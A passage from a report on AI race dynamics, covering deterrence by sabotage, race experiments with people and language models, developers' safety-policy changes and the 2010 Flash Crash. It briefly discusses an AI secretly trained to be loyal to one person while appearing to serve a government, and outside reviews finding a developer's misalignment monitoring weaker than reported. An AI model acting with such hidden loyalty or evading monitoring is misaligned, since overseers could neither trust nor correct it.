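American officials usually give a blunter reason for wanting to be ahead. President Trump has said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme, modelled on the Manhattan Project, to reach AGI first. Rendall and colleagues say the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned. A government that wants the lead for its own sake may not use any of it to work on safety.

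The actor that pauses must also be the one that holds the lead. The best Chinese models trail the best American ones by an average of seven months, according to Epoch AI, but the leading American companies are much closer to each other. If Anthropic spent five months on extra safety work, OpenAI or Google would probably overtake it before any Chinese company caught up. The United States could therefore use its national lead for safety work only if all its leading developers slowed down together.

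Even if one country is clearly ahead, the other might not slow down. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either pause, which is completely safe, or race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe. When the states are nearly level, fear of being overtaken tends to make both race unless they consider a catastrophe extremely harmful. When one is clearly ahead, it may prefer to pause because it is likely to win anyway, but the other may see a small chance of overtaking it and keep racing.

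A catastrophe caused by the trailing state would hurt the leader too, so the leader has a reason to share what it learns about safety. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States did this during the Cold War, when it gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which help prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

*How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* argues that it also matters which country leads. Because the United States is ahead now, a Chinese lead would probably be narrow, with both countries racing recklessly. The United States has a better chance of a wide lead. So even someone who trusts the two governments equally has a reason to prefer an American lead, unless that lead would also be narrow.

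### How a lead can disappear

A rival that copies a model's weights gets the results of training without paying for it. In the "Lock Down the Labs" section of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner complained that American labs compared their security with that of "random tech startups" rather than with that of defence projects.

Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, argues that the United States could lose its lead in AI through theft. In July 2026, the cybersecurity startup Hacktron broke into OpenAI by taking control of two employees' accounts. Harjas worries most about the theft of an AI that does AI research better than people. China could then speed up its work in the same way, just when the United States had hoped to use its lead to work on safety. Harjas concludes that American labs shouldn't build more capable AI until they can keep out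 hackers backed by a foreign state.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) goes further, claiming that China has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab. That is hard to reconcile with a seven-month gap, unless the spies are missing the most valuable secrets or Chinese developers lack the chips to use them. A chip shortage would also limit how many copies of a stolen AI researcher China could run.

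Rivals can also use distillation without breaking in, since it needs only a stronger model's answers. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, reports that developers may be able to stop direct attempts fairly easily. It is harder to prevent a rival from buying other people's conversations with the model.

### Nobody outside to correct it

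A leader that kept its lead and built a safe AI would still have great power over everyone else. Bostrom raises this objection to his own idea. If one state among many goes bad, its people can leave, other states can overtake or invade it, and more successful societies can inspire reform. None of this could happen under a bad singleton, since nothing would exist outside it. Surveillance might also let it stay in power forever. A good singleton could keep a variety of societies within it as insurance, but only if whoever was in charge wanted to.

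Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that an AI able to overpower foreign armies would give its controllers the same advantage over their own country. The controllers might be the leaders of one company, the head of a government project or part of the security establishment, and any of them would find it much easier to carry out a coup.

Tom Davidson and his colleagues at Forethought share this worry. Would-be dictators have always needed many people to help them, and some of those people may refuse. AI that could do the work of soldiers and officials would remove this obstacle. They also fear that someone could secretly train a system to be loyal to that person while it appeared to serve the government.

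Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence would need to follow moral or constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions, just as soldiers should refuse illegal orders. Working out those principles would take time and public debate, and a secret race allows little of either. They also doubt that any institution could restrain such a powerful system. If none could, a democracy that won the race could at best hope for a kind despot.

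A single dominant developer could also spread one flaw everywhere. Hospitals, armies and power companies might all use the same model, like the ten banks in the earlier example. With no independently trained system to compare it with, people would be less likely to notice the flaw before it did harm.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, prefers a world with many centres of power and wants to make it safer. In his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, he argued for speeding up technologies, such as encryption and better protection against airborne disease, that help people defend themselves without relying on a central authority. If attacks are less likely to succeed, people have less need for a dominant protector.

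Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, reply that giving everyone powerful AI often favours attackers. They fear that AI systems with the skills of hackers and virologists would help small groups cause catastrophes. The balance between attack and defence probably differs by field. A software company can send a security fix to millions of computers overnight, but making and distributing a new vaccine takes months. Rendall and colleagues think steering AI towards defence may be more feasible than restricting its capabilities, though they say researchers still need to find out whether and how this would work.

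### The Manhattan trap

Trying to become the only leader could intensify the race. Katzke and Futerman argue this from two assumptions behind the American case for racing: that the first country with superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally to survive.

If so, China and Russia have good reason to fear an American project. An AI that could disable their nuclear weapons would leave them at the mercy of the United States, so they might attack its data centres or chip factories before the project was finished. In one war game about an AI race, the countries that were behind regularly resorted to direct military conflict.

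Katzke and Futerman consider three ways in which the United States might avoid a serious risk of war:

- Its rivals might not realise how important superintelligence is. But then they wouldn't be racing, and the United States would have no reason to race either.
- It might keep the project secret. But the project's data centres, power use and supply chains would probably give it away.
- China might hold off because it thinks it can win. But that requires a very close race, in which neither side has time to spare for safety.

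Better security doesn't solve the problem, because if China can't keep up by stealing the research, it has more reason to attack. Even without a war, progress that produces a decisive advantage would be hard to control. The leader's AI would have to improve very quickly, before other states could catch up or intervene, leaving little time to develop new safety methods.

A government might still decide to build superintelligence. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If it considers both outcomes equally disastrous, building is the smaller risk. But if building also had a 15% chance (an invented figure) of provoking a ruinous war, the total risk of building would be 1 − 0.9 × 0.85, or 23.5%, and the United States would do better to hold back.

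Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. Each state would rather that both held back than win alone, but it will race if it expects the other to. To illustrate this, they give each state a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, their description implies that it gets 2 and the other gets 0, although their table prints these two numbers the other way round. A state that thinks its rival will hold back with probability p should do the same if

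10p > 2p + (1 − p),

which means p must be above 1/9, or about 11%. That is a low bar, but it depends on how little a lone winner gains. If winning alone were worth 9, each state would need to be more than 50% confident in the other. If it were worth more than 10, both would race however much they trusted each other, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

The trap applies only to countries seeking a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman distinguish this from a general lead in technology, which needn't threaten anyone's nuclear deterrent. But rivals may find it hard to tell the difference, especially if politicians talk about dominance. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that presenting AI as a matter of national security makes the dangerous world Aschenbrenner describes more likely.

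Rendall and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in their October 2026 paper on the "triple risk" of an AI race: the United States could lose the race, start a war or lose control of the AI. They also find a gap in Aschenbrenner's plan. He seems to assume that China wouldn't attack while the United States was building superintelligence. Afterwards, either China would have to accept American terms, or the United States would have to disarm China and overthrow its government with acceptable losses.

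### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage could prevent a race. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate in which neither side attacks because both would be destroyed. Under MAIM, a state that tried to achieve sole dominance in AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They would have reason to, because the state could dominate them if the project succeeded and would endanger everyone if it lost control of the AI.

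A rival could begin with covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run. If that failed, it could turn to open cyberattacks and finally to physical attacks on data centres. *Against racing to AGI* points out that both sides would then slow down, whereas in a race each tries to slow only the other.

According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), deterrence would require clear limits that rivals could monitor, and states able and willing to carry out their threats. Security at AI projects would have to be strong enough to keep models away from criminals and terrorists but weak enough for rival states to observe and sabotage the projects. That conflicts with Aschenbrenner's advice to lock down the labs, since the measures that protect a lead from theft also hide it from rivals.

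Sabotage would also have to come in time. Suppose a rival needs four months to notice a dangerous project, one to decide what to do and one to act. It can stop a project that takes a year to get from the agreed limit to a decisive lead, but not one that takes five months. If the attack delays the project by only two months, the rival soon has to attack again. AI is also much harder to count than missiles, and Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction.

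The other major objection is that sabotage could escalate into war. Better defences might eventually make covert sabotage and cyberattacks useless, and *Against racing to AGI* warns that only the threat of missile strikes would then remain. In nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM it would have to strike first, possibly against a nuclear power that hadn't attacked anyone.

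Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China starting such a war over apparently harmless research. But they think a government might take the risk if it could see that its rival's AI was rapidly improving itself, as the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis. A state could therefore dismiss its rival's threat as a bluff until its own project was far enough along to provoke a real attack.

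### The number of actors, the gap and the rules

People who argue about a dominant actor often treat three variables as one: how many independent actors there are, how far apart they are, and whether common rules bind them. Each can change without the others. Stealing a leader's model narrows the gap but leaves the number of developers unchanged. A merger between two leading companies reduces the number, but the new company may still have a close rival. A limit on how fast everyone may develop AI need not change the number of developers or the gap between them.

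Bostrom's argument is mainly about rules. His singleton can contain many independent groups, as long as a central authority can bind them all. Aschenbrenner's argument depends on the size of the leader's lead over its rivals, and on its willingness to give up some of it for safety. The formal models in which a lone developer takes more care are about the number of actors. The fear of a coup involves both the number of actors and the size of the lead, since a small group becomes most dangerous when nobody else is strong enough to resist it.

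A common rule could therefore remove much of the pressure to hurry without putting one actor in charge. Airlines compete fiercely, but none can legally get ahead by skipping the safety inspections that all must pass. States have no regulator above them, though *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Trump said in November 2026 that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. A world body strong enough to impose a rule on the United States and China would have some of the power that makes a singleton dangerous. The two governments could avoid creating such a body if each could check that the other was complying.

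## Do developers under pressure take more risk? The evidence

The race models predict that developers with close rivals take risks that a lone developer would avoid. The best test would compare developers that have close rivals with similar developers that don't, but nobody has found two suitable groups. The existing evidence comes from an experiment in which people played a simplified race, a repeat of it with language models, and the public record of AI companies weakening or keeping their safety promises while they competed.

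### People in a simulated race

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han published *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* in July 2026. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and based their main analysis on 338. Participants played companies racing in pairs. In each round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so players didn't know when the race would end.

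The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points. In a tie, each player won 50. A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the group's maximum risk (10%, 60% or 90%) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe.

For a race of nine rounds, the average length, these rules imply the following expected payoffs:

| What a player does | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
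|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe, against a rival who is always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe once, against a rival who is always Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always Unsafe, against a rival who is always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

Against a careful rival, a single Unsafe choice wins the whole prize and adds little risk, so players face the same temptation to undercut each other as in Armstrong and colleagues' model. If both always choose Unsafe, they end up much worse off than two careful players at the two higher risk levels. At the 10% level they do slightly better, so that version hardly poses a dilemma.

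Before collecting data, Domingos and Han registered two main predictions: that people would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's general taste for risk, measured with a separate choice between gambles, would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. People behaved almost identically at 60% and 90%. They seem to have taken more risks in the 10% group, which the researchers added later, although one caption in the paper gives the opposite result.

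The researchers chose the analyses behind the rivalry results after seeing these failures. The clearest result is that people tended to follow their opponents. In one of the simpler statistical models, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it.

The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker. In the most detailed model, players who had fallen behind were more likely to choose Unsafe, but the effect was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was no longer significant when the researchers left out each player's first choice (p = 0.113). The effect was also estimated for pairs in which both players had just chosen Safe. For a player who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimated effect is in the opposite direction.

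The experiment's rules may also explain part of the effect. Only winners could suffer a setback, so players who were behind risked nothing by choosing Unsafe unless they caught up. A real developer in second place could still be ruined by an accident it caused, and the accident could also harm other people. The experiment left out harm to others.

The study's biggest limitation as evidence about racing is that everyone had a rival. The researchers varied the risk but kept the competition constant, so they can't tell how often the same people would have chosen Unsafe without competition. To find out, researchers could have half the pairs play the same game with the prize awarded by lottery. Unsafe would still pay more per round but would no longer help anyone win, so the difference between the groups would show how much the contest mattered. To test the effect of falling behind, researchers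 could pair people with a program randomly assigned to be ahead or behind.

### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, reported what happened when language models played the game under the same rules. Domingos and Han were among the co-authors. Seven models each supplied 60 sequences of choices, which the researchers compared with those of 340 people over the first five rounds:

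| Player | Share of choices that were Unsafe |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

People varied much more than any one model did. The researchers sorted the sequences into eleven common patterns and found people in all eleven, while every run of Claude Opus 5 fell into two. The models also reacted to different things. An opponent's last move best predicted what people and Claude Sonnet 5 did next, but the gap between the players mattered most for GPT-5-nano, and the level of risk for two of the Gemini models.

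Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five players. Adding players did not steadily increase Unsafe choices, and the pattern varied by model. For GPT-5-nano, a short description of the company's executive could reverse the effect of falling behind. With no description, the model chose Unsafe 33% of the time when last and 20% when leading. When the prompt described an executive with a high tolerance for risk, the figures were 50% when last and 63% when leading.

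The models may not have understood the race. The researchers gave a detailed comprehension test to a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which wasn't one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time. Showing it the consequences of each option raised its share of Unsafe choices from 52% to 61%. These results are a warning against using language models as stand-ins for company executives. They are even weaker evidence than the human experiment on whether rivalry causes risk-taking, since the models always had rivals too.

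### OpenAI's rule about careless rivals

Real companies have more to lose than a few points, and some have written their rivals into their safety rules. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), in the version dated 15 April 2025, deals with the possibility that another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities but without comparable safeguards. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust its own safeguards in that area, but only if:

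- it judges that doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the adjustment;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this provision, but even a company that cared nothing for market share could justify it, because guarding its own model prevents less harm when attackers can already get help from an unguarded one. The last condition also stops two developers that both follow it from repeatedly undercutting each other, though a third developer without such a rule could lead both to lower their safeguards almost to its level.

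The provision is evidence that OpenAI planned for pressure from careless rivals, but it doesn't show that the company gave in to any. OpenAI must announce each adjustment, so researchers could later check whether it loosened safeguards only after rivals' releases.

Not every relaxation has to do with competitors. In the same revision, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk, saying the harm didn't meet its definition, which requires thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

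### Months of testing, then days

Four days before OpenAI published the revised framework, the Financial Times reported that the company had sharply cut the time for safety testing. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), an Investing.com summary. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that GPT-4 was tested for six months and the o3 model for only days. Sources said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. One tester, quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, thought the company should have become more cautious.

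When the publication Obsolete asked about the report, an OpenAI spokesperson referred it to the new framework, which describes automated tests that can keep up with frequent releases, along with occasional, slower checks by experts. OpenAI also said that advances in reasoning allowed it to improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run.

This is fairly direct evidence that rivalry shortened testing, because people close to the work named the rivals. But other things also changed between GPT-4 and o3. OpenAI had better automated tests, and a smaller improvement may need less checking than a big one. A company without rivals might have cut testing from six months to two, but perhaps not to a few days.

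Surprise launches by rivals would offer a better comparison. If OpenAI recorded how long it planned to test each model and how long it actually did, an auditor could see whether tests became shorter after a competitor unexpectedly released a strong model. Such a launch suddenly raises the pressure but leaves the staff, the tools and the model under test the same.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

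In September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts. It dropped that promise on 24 February 2026. The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says Anthropic "cannot commit to following" those industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

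Anthropic's argument in the policy closely resembles the race models. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It said this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

An appendix lists two situations in which the company would still delay a highly capable model:

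- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It would then delay as needed until it could make a strong case that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures. It would then delay until its own were at least as good.

Neither commitment applies to a close race with even one careless competitor, where the race models predict the deepest cuts to safety. A company that took Armstrong and colleagues' model as advice might write much the same policy, using a lead to improve safety but not giving up first place. Anthropic has since revised the policy several times, reaching version 3.3 by the end of May.

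This is the change on record that a company most openly blamed on its rivals. An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. Firstpost reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider.

However, the company also had reasons that would have applied to a developer with no competitors. Anthropic (2026) said that it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before the results came in. The old policy might also have required some security measures that no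 single company could achieve. The research organisation RAND describes its highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible".

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz judged that competitive pressure, the usual explanation for the decision, was an oversimplification but didn't seem wrong. He reported that many people who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments.

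Anthropic did keep an earlier promise, and it later said the costs had been reasonable. In May 2025 it introduced the stricter protections its policy required for models that might help people make biological or chemical weapons. Keeping the promise it abandoned could have made it fall behind the leading developers. This fits the theory that competition weakens the most burdensome commitments first, but those commitments were also the hardest to carry out technically.

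The new policy offers a way to test whether competition causes developers to take more risk or is only their excuse for it. If Anthropic gained a clear lead and still continued development without a strong safety case, the second explanation would look more likely.

### Outside reviews of the replacement

Anthropic has replaced its promise to pause with a report every three to six months on the risks of its models, with outside review in some cases. The protection this gives depends on the quality of the reports.

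METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined the February 2026 claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research. METR concluded that the report didn't adequately support this claim. In a May note, METR (2026) said it expected Anthropic to change the public version and had written an updated review to account for the changes.

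In its August report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from very low to low. METR reviewed that section in October, and its best guess was that "low" was right, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

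A weak report could result from hurry or from the limits of the science. Bengio and colleagues point out that computer scientists can't yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid specific harmful behaviour, though engineers in older safety-critical industries often have to give such assurances about their systems. A monopoly would face the same difficulty. If competition is the main cause, the reports should improve when Anthropic has more time between models. If they don't, the limits of the science are the more likely explanation.

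### What the critics add

On 18 November 2026, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February policy change. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster.

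Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic engineer, had made a similar charge when he resigned in September, saying that AI companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

An engineer has seen things that outsiders haven't, so his alarm deserves some weight. But the signatories were mostly judging decisions that Anthropic had already announced and explained. Signatories who accept the company's account of why it dropped its promise don't add independent evidence that competition was the reason, however many there are.

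### When developers held back

In April 2026, Anthropic released its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations, to help them secure their software, because the model was so good at hacking. The company didn't offer a model of the same class for general use until 9 June, and that model passed some requests to a weaker one. So for about two months, Anthropic gave up ordinary sales of its strongest model, even though customers can easily switch suppliers.

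The restricted release of Mythos Preview counts against the simplest version of the race argument, in which no developer ever waits. It is less of a problem for formal models of the race, because a developer with a lead can give up some of it to be more careful. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws. The restricted release may also have had commercial benefits, such as publicity and closer ties with large customers. The evidence would be stronger if a developer held back a model after a rival had released an equally capable one.

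Other companies have accepted extra safety work while competing. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot study in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part early in 2026, on the risks from AI agents working inside their companies. These measures were probably much less of a burden than a long pause would be. They are good evidence that companies can take some precautions while competing, but not that they can take burdensome ones.

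### Different conduct in the same race

Companies in the same market differ in how careful they are, so competitive pressure alone does not determine a developer's caution. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France. Since the previous edition, Meta had risen from sixth place to fourth, while xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh. OpenAI ranked first for risk assessment because it used a broader set of tests and worked with outside testers, little more than a year after the reports of its rushed testing.

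All three failing companies are outside the leading group of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. This is consistent with the idea that falling behind makes developers careless, but companies that are behind may also have less money for safety staff, or owners who care less about safety. Mistral objected to the method, telling Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026) that the index penalises open-weight models, whose users can build in the safety controls they need. The institute isn't neutral either, since it campaigns on the dangers of AI. It also helped fund Han's work on the race experiment.

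Researchers could separate these explanations by following the same company over several years as its distance from the frontier changes. If the company became more careless each time it fell behind and more careful again when it caught up, that would be much better evidence than a single ranking.

Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually reversed their bans on military uses, joining xAI and Mistral in seeking defence partnerships. These similar changes suggest a shared cause, which could have been fear of losing contracts to each other, greater demand from governments or a different political mood. Rivalry would be the better explanation if each company changed its rules soon after a competitor won a contract that its own rules had kept it from seeking.

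### What experts believe

Expert opinion supports the worry about competition more strongly than any of these cases does. Bengio and colleagues note that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to less cautious competitors, and that governments may face a similar choice if they think other countries are taking fewer precautions. But they say only that developers "may face" a trade-off between speed and safety, and they add that there is limited evidence on how well voluntary measures work in the long term.

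*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports expert estimates of the harm that 24 AI risks could cause over the next five years. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and then revise their answers. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts took part in up to three rounds. For each risk, those with relevant knowledge divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm. The highest level, catastrophe, meant something like more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or the collapse of democracy worldwide.

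The experts rated "competitive dynamics" as one of the most severe risks, with an average of 3.49 out of 5, level with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. They put the chance of a catastrophe from competition at 16.6% if governments and companies carried on as usual and 7% with "pragmatic" measures, one of the largest reductions for any of the risks. The study didn't define those measures in detail, so the experts may have had quite different policies in mind.

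The percentages are rough. The panel consisted of specialists in AI risk, who may worry more than most people in the field, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such experts often give higher probabilities to extreme events than skilled forecasters do. The figures also can't be added together because the risks overlap. For example, an attack using a model that a company had rushed out could count under competition, weapons or dangerous capabilities. When all the experts named the three risks that concerned them most, competition was not in the top five.

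A more basic problem with using the survey to settle whether rivalry makes developers careless is that its definition of competition assumed the answer. The experts read that competition was "increasing the risk they release unsafe and error-prone systems", so they were estimating only how much harm this would do. A more useful survey would leave that out and ask for the chance of the same catastrophe in two cases, one with several developers close together and one with a single developer far ahead.

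## Do interacting systems destabilise each other? The evidence

Financial markets have the longest record of rival owners' automated systems reacting to each other. The best-studied failure in these markets is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices collapsed and largely recovered in just over half an hour. Staff of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), released their findings on 30 September 2010, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

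### The Flash Crash, minute by minute

The trouble began in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large US companies, with each contract worth about $50,000. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues reconstructed the trading from the exchange's records of every transaction, which covered more than 15,000 accounts over four days. The timeline below combines their work with the regulators' findings and the account of CME Group, which runs the exchange. Times are for New York.

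| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | On an already volatile day, a mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as a hedge for shares it owns |
| 2:32 to 2:45 | The program sells about 35,000 contracts. Some of the buyers sell shares at the same time, which carries the fall into the stock market |
| About 2:45:28 | Sales of 1,100 contracts push the price down by 12.75 points, or 1.2%, in half a second. Offers to buy have shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning |
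| 2:45:28 | The exchange's software pauses trading in the E-mini for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes. The price steadies and then starts to climb |
| 2:40 to 3:00 | In the stock market, more than 20,000 trades take place at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40 |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is nearly back to where it was before the drop |

The fund's program sold contracts at a target rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The regulators noted that the same fund had sold as many contracts in one day within the previous year. That time, people entered some of the orders, the programs took price and time into account, and the sale took more than five hours, compared with about 20 minutes on 6 May.

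High volume usually means that many people want to trade, but much of that afternoon's volume came from high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and try to hold very little at any time. These programs began passing the same contracts back and forth. In the 14 seconds before the pause, the regulators found, high-frequency traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more than before. A program that followed the fund's rule would have treated this trading as room for 2,430 more sales (nine per cent of 27,000), although the high-frequency traders had, on balance, bought only about 200 contracts from everyone else.

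Kirilenko and colleagues identified 16 fast-trading accounts, which together never held more than about 4,000 contracts during the four days, too few to absorb a sale of this size. Slower intermediaries held at most 1,500. Shortly before the pause, the fast traders sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and prices fell significantly further. In an earlier draft of *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011) concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse.

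The fast traders seem to have done so by behaving normally. Kirilenko and colleagues found that their purchases and sales had the same statistical relationship with price changes while prices collapsed as on the three days before the crash. Their programs didn't need to malfunction, because they were responding to an unusually large and careless order with rules that had worked on ordinary days. This is close to what Hammond and colleagues mean by systems that fail together.

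Researchers still dispute parts of this account. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the fund's program never sold at whatever price buyers were offering, but two academics found that half its orders did. In 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with trying to push prices down by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. He later pleaded guilty, but how much his orders contributed to the crash is uncertain. In none of these accounts does a single faulty program cause the whole collapse.

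### What circuit breakers do

The five-second pause in the E-mini was a circuit breaker. Stop orders are standing instructions to sell once the price falls to a certain level, and one such sale can lower the price enough to trigger the next. If CME's software detects that a chain of these sales would push the price outside a set range, which for the E-mini was six points in either direction, it halts trading. Traders can still place, change or cancel orders during the pause, and an auction then sets a new price.

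On 6 May the E-mini rallied more than 40 points after its auction. One rebound isn't enough to show that the pause caused it, since such low prices might have attracted buyers anyway. But the stock market offers a rough comparison, because the pause covered only the E-mini. Many individual shares kept falling after the E-mini had begun to recover.

The SEC and the exchanges responded with a trial of circuit breakers for single shares. If the price of a share in the S&P 500 rose or fell by 10% within five minutes, trading in it stopped for another five minutes, as PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report* explains. Halts for the whole US stock market had existed since 1988. Under the current rules, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day.

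The 7% limit halted the market four times in March 2020, as investors reacted to the COVID-19 pandemic. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without doing harm. The group's members were exchanges, the brokers' self-regulator and advisers from trading firms, so they were partly judging their own rules. The World Federation of Exchanges, the industry's trade body, announced a similar verdict in *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*.

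A halt may calm a market without stopping its fall. On three of those four days the index closed below the level that had triggered the halt, including 16 March, when it crossed the limit one second after the opening and ended the day down 12%. Researchers also can't observe how the index would have moved on the same days without a halt.

South Korea has used trading halts even more often. On 6 November 2026 the exchange in Seoul halted trading for 20 minutes after its main index fell more than 8% within three minutes of opening. It was the exchange's tenth circuit breaker of the year, according to The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026). Xinhua's *S. Korean stocks plunge over 8 pct amid tech sell-offs* (2026) reported that the exchange also restricted selling by programs soon after trading resumed. Both outlets traced the fall to worries about American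 data centres. A halt gives investors time to check whether programs are driving prices down by reacting to each other's sales, but prices will fall anyway if the news really is bad.

Exchanges have advantages that other places where AI agents interact usually lack. The E-mini trades on a single platform, so one switch can halt all trading in it. US shares trade on many exchanges, but these adopt uniform rules under the SEC's supervision. Prices are also visible to everyone, so the rule for halting trading can be based on them. Exchanges can also undo trades, and they cancelled nearly 21,000 from the Flash Crash as erroneous. No exchange can undo the damage if one company's agent deletes another's files or publishes a patient's records.

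Market circuit breakers can interfere with each other. On 24 August 2015, safeguards on the New York Stock Exchange delayed the opening of many shares. Exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares, were already trading, but nearly half the shares they held had not opened on the exchange. Investors had trouble telling what the funds were worth, and prices plunged. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* describes how this set off 1,278 trading halts. The delayed openings and the halts each worked as intended, but together they left investors with fewer prices to go by.

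### Knight Capital's bad morning

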